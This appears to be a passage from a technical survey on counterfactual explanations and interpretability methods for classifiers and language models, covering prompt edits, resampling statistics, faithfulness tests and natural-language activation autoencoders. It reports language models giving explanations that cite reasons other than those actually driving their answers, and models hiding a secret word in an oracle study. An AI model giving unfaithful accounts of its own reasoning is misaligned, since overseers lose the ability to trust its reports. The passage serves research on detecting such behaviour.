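Some published systems return a candidate even when none flips the label. Classifier-guided validation, for example, returns the one closest to the original. This is harmless in a benchmark, where it counts as a failure, but a person who reads the candidate as a counterfactual would form a false belief about the classifier.

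In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at American Express have a language model classify a review and explain its decision by naming the words behind it. The model also writes a counterfactual, and a program checks whether it flips the model's own label. If it does, the model uses both texts to choose the words; otherwise it uses only the original.

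Tan and colleagues score the chosen words by masking them and asking the model to fill the gaps so that the label changes. On 100 sentences from film reviews, replacing the one word that GPT-4o considered most important flipped its label 69% of the time with the counterfactual's help and 62% without. The counterfactual made no difference on 100 Amazon reviews. The fallback is sensible, but the reader gets a list of words either way, so the system would need to state whether a tested counterfactual supports the list.

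When the system finds no counterfactual, the message shown instead should say only that it tested a certain number of changes and none of them worked. It shouldn't say that no small change would have altered the decision, because failed attempts can support that claim only when the possible changes form a grid small enough to search completely. In one example, the premise describes a ballerina on her toes, and BERT classified it as contradicting the sentence "The ballerina hates this". Over five attempts to change the answer to "neutral", the language model added a cityscape, a standing ovation, a sunrise and a crowded beach, and BERT's answer stayed the same. This doesn't show that the decision was hard to change, since none of the additions had much to do with whether she hated it.

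Abstaining also affects which decisions get explained. People would mostly receive counterfactuals for decisions that are easy to flip, so someone who studied a collection of them might think the explained model is less stable than it is.

### False successes from repeated tries

Retrying creates another problem if the explained model's output varies between runs. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and the model gives the target label in 5% of runs simply because it answers at random. One test would wrongly pass this edit 5% of the time. If $q$ is that probability and the loop makes up to $K+1$ independent attempts with edits like this, the probability of at least one false success is

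$$1 - (1-q)^{K+1} = 1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.265$$

The loop would therefore report a counterfactual in 26.5% of cases where it had found nothing. Raising $K$ improves the flip rate but also increases this percentage.

The share of false successes among the edits people see can be higher still. Say one edit in ten really works and produces the target label in 95% of runs, while the other nine produce it in 5%. Of every 1,000 attempts, 95 pass because the edit works and 45 pass by luck, so 32% of the counterfactuals shown are false. If only one edit in fifty works, 72% are false. The loop's successes are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest texts, where it needs the most attempts.

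The remedy is to confirm an edit on new runs before showing it. The run that ended the search can't count towards this, because the loop selected the edit for passing it. If the program runs the edit five more times and accepts it only if at least four runs give the target label, an effective edit passes about 98% of the time and an ineffective one about 3 times in 100,000. Only edits that have already passed once need these extra runs, so the added computation is small. If an edit fails, the loop can keep searching. The original text also needs repeated runs, because its label may have been a fluke.

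This matters most when the explained model is itself a large language model. Tan and colleagues tested each counterfactual once at temperature 0, so their results may not carry over to the same model at the higher temperatures that many applications use. Beckers (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that, for a model that answers at random, a counterfactual concerns what the output "would – or might" have been. The explanation could then give the rate of an outcome before and after the change, for example that the model refused the loan in 19 of 20 runs on the original application and in 2 of 20 on the changed one.

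BERT and RoBERTa normally give the same label every time they read the same text, so random variation in their labels should not have inflated iFlip's flip rates. In one printed example, however, the language model returned what looks like the same pair of sentences over five rounds, about a man meditating in a business suit, and BERT's label switched back and forth between "neutral" and "contradiction". Wang and colleagues attribute this to instability near the decision boundary. A deterministic classifier would change its label only if the versions differed slightly in ways that don't show in print, such as spacing. If so, running the same edit again would not reveal the instability, and the program would also have to test versions with trivial changes in wording or layout.

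### Edits that exploit a quirk

An adversarial example is an input someone altered slightly to make a model output the wrong label. Searching for one closely resembles searching for a counterfactual, and a loop that rewards any small edit that flips the label can find either. BAE, one of the baselines for iFlip, is a method for attacking classifiers. It swaps words for substitutes that fit the context, and it changed BERT's label for 55% of film reviews while leaving their meaning almost the same (a similarity of 0.976).

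In their instructions to the people who rated their edits, Wang and colleagues gave an invented example. A classifier labels the sentence "The company reported lower profits this quarter" as business. Changing "this quarter" to "this sports quarter" changes the label to sports. The counterfactual is valid and adds only one word, but they recommended a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 for completeness because the sentence is still about business.

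The low score is arguably justified. People who ask why an article counts as business expect to learn what sort of article would count as sports, and "sports quarter" doesn't tell them. It may not even help them predict the classifier's next decision, since an edit that works on one sentence may fail on all others.

The opposing view is that the edit does what an explanation should, because it shows that, for this classifier, one misplaced word outweighs the rest of the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues write that counterfactuals can expose biases against minorities, reliance on spurious correlations and vulnerability to manipulation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed FIZLE partly for stress-testing classifiers. For those purposes, an edit that changes both the topic and the label is uninformative, because the classifier did what it should.

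The second view fits the word "faithful" better. Marking down a valid edit because the classifier's behaviour looks silly is a judgement of plausibility, and it would hide the silliest behaviour most effectively. Judging edits this way also limits what the iFlip user study can show. Three participants rated each method's edits of ten news articles, and gave iFlip an average of 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, against 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. Under those instructions, the scores mostly reflect how convincingly an edit changed the subject of the article, and are only weak evidence of how well it explained BERT.

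Language models may also be poor at finding a classifier's quirks in the first place. Nguyen and colleagues found that their edits worked well on accurate classifiers because the language model was drawing on its own knowledge of what makes a review positive or a sentence contradictory, not on how the classifier reasons. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues took the edits that Llama had revised for BERT, using its own critiques, and ran them on RoBERTa, which had not been used in the revision loop. RoBERTa's label changed for 94.2% of the film reviews and 78.2% of the news articles, compared with 99.6% and 90.0% for BERT. An edit that flips a classifier it was never tested on is probably a real change of sentiment or topic, so it shows accurately how BERT behaves, but most competent classifiers would behave the same way.

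Testing the classifier on more sentences can settle part of the disagreement. If inserting "sports" flips the label of one business sentence, a program can insert the word into a few hundred others. If many of their labels flip too, the classifier relies on the word, and the edit, though strange, was a good explanation of a flawed classifier. If only the original label flips, the edit is still valid, but it describes an accident at one point on the decision boundary, and a person who generalised from it would be wrong about nearly every other sentence.

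## Editing prompts and resampling to explain open-ended answers

When someone asks a chatbot to explain a piece of code or write a story, the answer is free text, so there is no label that an edit to the prompt could change. The answer also varies from run to run, so a counterfactual claim has to compare rates, such as how often the model makes a particular mistake with the original prompt and with an edited one. Testing the claim requires a description of the behaviour, a way to recognise it, and many answers to each prompt.

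### From a label to a rate

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, give four reasons why the classical definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't fit text generators:

- It assumes that the output is a single number or category.
- It usually treats the input as an unordered set of features, but order and grammar matter in a prompt.
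- The result depends on what replaces the removed part, and with text one can delete it, mask it or paraphrase it.
- The output varies, so running the same prompt again may already produce the change that the explanation was supposed to account for.

Their solution is to add a classifier that checks each generated text for one characteristic, such as toxicity. They run the generator and classifier several times on a prompt and combine the results into a score, such as the share of toxic texts. If $S$ is the prompt, $f$ the score and $\tau$ a threshold that the user chooses, then a set $E$ of words or sentences explains the behaviour when

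$$f(S) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(S \setminus E) < \tau$$

and no smaller part of $E$ would be enough. Goethals and colleagues call such a set minimal, but this is a weaker condition than being the smallest change that works. A pair of words can qualify even if some other single word would have done the job.

In the simplest example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment is negative. Removing "horrible" from the prompt makes the average positive, although many individual stories are still gloomy. The word therefore explains the negative average, but a user who wanted gloomy stories to be very rare would need a different explanation, and there might not be one.

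The algorithm first replaces each word in turn with underscores, generates new texts and computes the new score. If masking a word takes the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has five explanations or runs out of time.

In one test, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. With OLMo, the count fell to 0 when the algorithm masked "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation", and to 1 when it masked "challenges" or "to".

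The last of these is odd, because "to" has no political content. Half the words in the headline had almost the same effect, so perhaps any gap makes OLMo write something other than a typical news article. The explanation is valid because the article does stop leaning right, but it would mislead a reader who thought it was about politics.

Combining explanations from many headlines gave a more useful result. Goethals and colleagues picked the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, including "Netanyahu" and "lawsuit". For 100 new headlines with many of these words, 49.8% of OLMo's articles leaned right, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the figure to 31.4% without changing the topics, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the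 topics alone.

The missing control is a set of headlines with synonyms for other words. In a separate experiment on negative sentiment in stories, they did include a control of this kind. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of that improvement came from paraphrasing as such. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the explanations, because in about a third of cases the random choice included a sentence that they had named.)

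### From a strange answer to a tested cause

Someone has to tell that algorithm which characteristic to look for, and it can only mask words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which uses language models both to choose what to look for and to edit the prompt. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built CHIVE to test tools that describe a model's activations and to train models to predict their own behaviour, but its investigations are also explanations in their own right.

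An investigation has four stages:

1. **Sampling.** The explained model answers each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour in them is, from 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the answers go forward. Opus also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
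3. **Investigation.** An Opus agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. It makes about 10 to 15 edits in a thorough investigation and 5 to 8 in a cheaper one. The explained model answers each edited prompt afresh, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. **Judging.** Opus scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's written explanation. The evaluation data include only investigations that average at least 8 over five such scores.

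In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function `randomNum(max, min)` returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. When called with 10 and 2, it multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

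The agent suspected the names of the parameters. It tested this along with several other ideas:

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
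| User asks for bugs in the function | 43% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relies on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic. Gemma usually got the range wrong even when a comment in the code explained that `max` was a multiplier and `min` an offset. The last row rules out the rest of the script as the source of confusion.

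Changing the prompt can't explain a behaviour that occurs whatever the prompt contains. Goethals and colleagues note that their algorithm would find nothing for models that lean the same way politically on every topic. CHIVE's agent can, however, test how widely a behaviour occurs. When one of the explained models replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, the agent found that the model did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

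### What thirty answers can show

Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out edits with results in between, because sampling error could easily put those results on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold.

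The size of that error is easy to calculate. If the real rates are $p_1$ on the original prompt and $p_2$ on the edited one, with $n$ answers to each, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With both rates at 50% and 30 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.25/30 + 0.25/30} \approx 0.129$, or about 13 points. An edit with no effect would appear to change the rate by 20 points or more about one time in six. The standard error is smaller when the rates are near 0% or 100%. For the renamed parameters, it is about 7 points, and the measured change was 83 points.

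The next table shows how often edits with different real effects would get each label, assuming one rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

| Real change | Labelled false | Left out | Labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 20 points | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| 30 points | 11% | 82% | 7% |
| 50 points | under 1% | 43% | 57% |
| 70 points | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

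The upper threshold works well because a measured change of 50 points is almost four standard errors from zero, so an edit that does nothing will hardly ever produce a claim labelled true. Even an edit with a real effect just under 30 points will rarely measure 50. However, the method misses some real causes. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of answers and an edit eliminates it, the change is only 40 points and the edit is excluded from the data.

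The lower threshold is less reliable. A measured change of 15 points is only about one standard error from 30, so roughly one edit in nine with a real effect of 30 points would get the wrong label. More importantly, labelling a claim false doesn't show that the edit had no effect. A third of edits with a real effect of 20 points would get this label, correctly, because 20 is less than 30. With the comment in Gemma's code, the error rate fell by 13 points, from 26 answers to 22. The standard error is about 10 points, so the comment may have done nothing or may have prevented a third of the errors.

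CHIVE also takes the original rate for every later comparison from the first 30 answers, the same ones in which Opus noticed the behaviour. Opus is more likely to notice a behaviour that happens to be unusually frequent in those answers, so the original rate tends to be too high, which makes later edits seem to reduce the behaviour. Measuring the original rate on 30 new answers would remove this bias and would require one extra batch per investigation. The bias can't matter much when a rate falls from 87% to 3%, but it could for changes close to a threshold.

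Goethals and colleagues used only 10 runs per version in their test of political leaning, which raises the standard error to 22 points at a rate of 50%. Suppose a ten-word headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and masking any one word doesn't change that rate. Each masked version would still have a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10, so there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the ten words would look like an explanation. Chance could account for some of the scores of 3 out of 10 that they report for Llama, but it is much less likely to produce scores of 0 or 1.

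### Filters and cost

Before using the claims as test questions, Karvonen and colleagues have language models filter them in three ways:

- **Concreteness.** A judge rates the proposed cause from 1 (a vague association) to 4 (a clear mechanism), and only claims with at least 3 stay. This removes cases such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt.
- **Reproducibility.** The claims describe edits by their purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", which someone could carry out in many ways. Another agent makes the edit again from the description and checks that the result holds. About 90% of the claims pass.
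- **A single change.** A judge looks for edits that altered several things at once. About 90% pass here too.

For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering. Most of the losses came at the first step, which also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The filters make the test questions fairer, but they also select behaviours with a neat explanation, so we can't tell from the final set how many strange answers have one. Karvonen and colleagues note that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause.

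A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for Opus: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the agent's work and $0.75 for the five judgements, of which the researchers think one would be enough. The cheaper version costs about $0.90, partly because it uses 10 answers per prompt instead of 30. These prices exclude the cost of generating the explained model's answers, which the researchers did on their own servers. At 30 answers each, 10 to 15 edits require 300 to 450 answers, so the total would be higher for a model available only through a paid service.

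That is cheap for research or for looking into a reported fault, but a company could hardly spend this much on every chatbot answer.

### Measured edits and written explanations

All the labels come from the measured changes. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the agent's written explanations as ground truth, even after the judge has approved them, because they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. Anyone can check a measured change by repeating the edit and counting the answers again, but the explanation is a language model's interpretation of about ten results, and other interpretations may fit them equally well.

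The report on `randomNum` claims more than the experiment measured. Written in the first person, as if by Gemma, it states that with the names `a` and `b` "I correctly identify the range" about 97% of the time. But the fixed question counts an answer as "no" both when it gives the correct range and when it doesn't summarise the range at all. So 29 of 30 answers avoided the error, but some of them may not have summarised the range.

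The report also overstates how much it ruled out. It marks as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because 43% of answers still contained the error when the user asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, a drop of 44 points with a standard error of about 11. This was the second-largest effect in the investigation, after that of the names, and a reader who saw only the word "refuted" would miss it. The request may have worked by making Gemma check the code more carefully, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Gemma was avoiding criticism.

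A third claim, that the error becomes more common the more strongly the names suggest limits, is only partly supported. The error was clearly more common with `upper` and `lower` (57%) than with the more neutral names. The report also places `range` and `offset` (20%) between the neutral names and the suggestive ones, but `multiplier` and `offset`, which it counts as not suggesting limits, had 10%. This difference is 6 answers against 3 and could easily be chance.

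The "ground truth" here also depends on a language model, because it is the rate at which Sonnet judges that answers contain the behaviour. Mistakes that Sonnet makes equally on both versions of a prompt will mostly cancel out in the difference, but mistakes that depend on the edit won't. For instance, the fixed question about `randomNum` mentions the `max` parameter by name, and the renamed function has no such parameter. Sonnet evidently handled this mismatch, because it still found the error in 57% of answers about `upper` and `lower`.

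Even so, Karvonen and colleagues draw a sensible distinction. A system that showed users a CHIVE investigation could put the table of edits first and present the written explanation as a hypothesis about it.

### Comparing a model's reasons with measured effects

Edits can also test the reasons a model gives for its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who liked helping people and was good at solving problems. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose A, now a woman, in 70 of 100 runs. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age, but never gender.

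To measure this generally, a second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The explained model answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The causal effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x'_j)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

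where $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ are the rewritten questions and $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to $x$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they match. For the nurses, the probabilities of A and B changed from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so swapping the genders has an effect of

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

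GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between this rate and each concept's causal effect. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answer and leaves out the others.

Fifty answers per version leave a lot of noise, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the effects for all the questions together. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. This makes better use of few samples, but the estimate for one question then partly reflects the others, which could hide an effect specific to that question.

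In one question from a test for social bias, a rich man and a low-income man both signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven temperature. When asked who was generally incompetent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
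|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o always gave the men's actions as a reason for its answer, although changing those actions had almost no effect. It never mentioned their wealth, which had by far the largest effect. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was just as ambiguous without that information, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason the models declined to choose. Matton and colleagues think that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social identity, and that the models' explanations leave this out. The edits show that mentioning wealth mattered, but not that safety training is the reason.

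The single score can hide an important omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34, even though GPT-3.5's explanations also left out wealth. GPT-3.5 scored well because the actions it cited also had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help, who was now rich. Its explanations left out a bias, which is arguably worse than leaving out caution.

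Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Across 30 questions from this test, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the order could change with other questions. All three models date from June 2024 or earlier.

### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit may change more than intended, and its measured effect includes every change. In another question from the bias test, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to decide who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o was supposed to swap only their races, but it also swapped their genders, producing a White woman who fidgets and a Black man who asks about prices. If the answer changes, the cause could be race, gender or the combination, but the method would count the whole change as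 an effect of race.

Edits can also change too little. When GPT-4o removed a patient's gender from a medical question, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his". A model that relied on gender could still infer it from the pronouns, so gender would appear to have no effect. The same can happen when two concepts carry the same information. For a patient with a heart attack, GPT-4o listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, but both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so one can't be removed while the other is kept. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts, and suggest changing several at once. The same problem arises with the applicant who qualifies for a loan through either income or collateral, since removing only one doesn't change the decision.

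Some removals turn the question into nonsense. For example, GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near a patient's ovary, but the question still asked what type of cell "this adnexal mass" came from.

Even a clean edit can have several interpretations. In one of CHIVE's cases, Gemma's introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" told a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this. The investigation concluded that Gemma writes about charity when the recipients are a concrete group rather than a vague one. But a crew is also smaller than a fan base and has worked with the star, and one swap can't separate these differences. Testing "neighbours", "cameramen" and "viewers" would help separate them.

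The `randomNum` investigation is stronger in this respect because the agent tried six sets of names, but each set changed both what the names meant and how familiar the function looked. JavaScript programmers often write a very similar function that multiplies by `(max - min)` instead of `max`. Called with 10 and 2, that function returns a number from 2 to 9, which is the answer Gemma gave. Gemma may have been misled by the meaning of the names, as the report concludes, or it may have recognised a familiar function and described the usual version. New names would reduce the error in either case. To separate the two explanations, the agent could have kept `max` and `min` and rewritten the arithmetic so that it no longer resembled the usual function. If the names alone were responsible, the error should have remained.

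## Descriptions of internal activations put to the test

Rewriting the arithmetic in `randomNum` would show, through Gemma's behaviour, whether it had mistaken the function for a familiar one. Researchers can also examine the activations Gemma computes while it reads the code. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers have built tools that translate activations into words. These tools work from measurements of the model being explained, but their translations can be wrong.

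### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ by adding up a few directions from a large, fixed set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Researchers call each direction $d_i$ a feature, meaning a pattern in the activations, not a part of the input. The number $a_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close match while keeping almost every $a_i$ at zero.

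A good training score guarantees that a few features are enough to rebuild most of an activation. Training uses no labels, so the score doesn't measure what the features mean. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and summarizing what they have in common.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test for such labels, which they used on single neurons. A language model reads the label and a passage, and guesses how active the neuron or feature will be on each word. The label's score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all words $t$:

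$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose a feature responds to anything Russian, but someone labelled it "alcoholic drinks" because the passages they read were full of vodka.

| | She | ordered | champagne | and | some | vodka | in | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
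| Simulated from "alcoholic drinks" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "Russia" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The wrong label scores 0.45 and the right one 0.97. The mistake shows up in the scores only because this passage contains champagne and Moscow. If vodka were the only relevant word, both labels would score 1. Most of the labels that Bills and colleagues tested scored poorly. They found a little over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, out of about 307,000 in GPT-2 XL.

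Even a high score shows only when a feature is active. Like an accurate probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training copies of the models being explained. The prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the copy's second layer, they scale each activation to the length of the copy's own activation at its placeholder and add the two together.

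The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it was using;
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

In all of these, the researchers can look up the right answer in the text that produced the activations. A good training score guarantees that the oracle can recover answers of this sort. But nobody has correct answers to train on for the questions people most want to ask, such as why a model made a mistake, so the score doesn't guarantee that the oracle can answer those.

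An oracle can also do well by inferring the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this through training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the explained model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part. Their oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though they still did so often.

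Asking the oracle repeatedly helps identify its more reliable answers. When the explained model was hiding a secret word, the oracle named it correctly 46.6% of the time. The researchers then took ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of these, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases. This filter works when wrong answers differ from one another. On yes/no questions, the oracles built on Qwen frequently answered "no" to everything, and an oracle that does this would give ten matching answers even when "no" is wrong.

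### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train on activations without knowing any right answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the explained model. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

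$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

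The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so both models first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text before each activation and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also teaches the verbaliser to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses. The fact that a description sounds like a report of thinking is therefore not evidence that it is one.

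### False sentences in good reconstructions

A high reconstruction score means that the description as a whole contains enough information for this reconstructor to recover most of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their objective doesn't enforce faithfulness, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still rely mainly on this score. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

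A false sentence can improve the reconstruction. One description of a text about Korean historical records falsely claimed that the text referred to a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", but the name still carries a lot of information about the subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to use for judging any particular claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. The researchers advise readers to trust broad themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

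*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well one released NLA's reconstructor separates true details from false ones. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two competing descriptions, and the test checked which result was closer to the real activation. The activation's own description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It did so only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one. That figure comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, which puts it only one and a half standard errors above chance.

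This draft covers a single NLA and treats the verbaliser's own description as true, although that description may also contain errors. But a human reader would probably do worse, because readers don't have the real activation to compare the description with.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the score. The reconstructor has to output a single activation, so it minimises its error by outputting the average of all the activations that fit the description. Two descriptions can therefore receive the same reward while fitting different activations. In one dimension, suppose one description fits −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. Both have an average of 0 and a mean squared error of 1. Lek and colleagues instead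 score a description by the whole range of activations compatible with it, and report that this limits the growth of invented claims.

Training for longer does not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 steps, the descriptions became less useful for dating a book or naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for 50 steps at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague and full of hedges. However, the language model that judged the claims could check them only against the text.

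### Changing the description to change the output

Claims about what the explained model is doing need a different test, an intervention on the activation itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, although the word had not yet appeared. This suggested that Opus had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. They tested the idea as follows:

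1. Rewrite the description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrot" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the reconstructor on both versions, and subtract the original result from the edited one to get a direction $\Delta$.
3. Add this direction to the real activation $h$, at that position only, and let Opus finish the couplet:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

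With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the two are at right angles. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly half. Some completions were incoherent, such as one that ended with a bracketed note about humorous context. The changed activation may have been outside the range that Opus normally produces, or the plan may also be stored elsewhere.

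Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a direction to the activation, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Replacement did change the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

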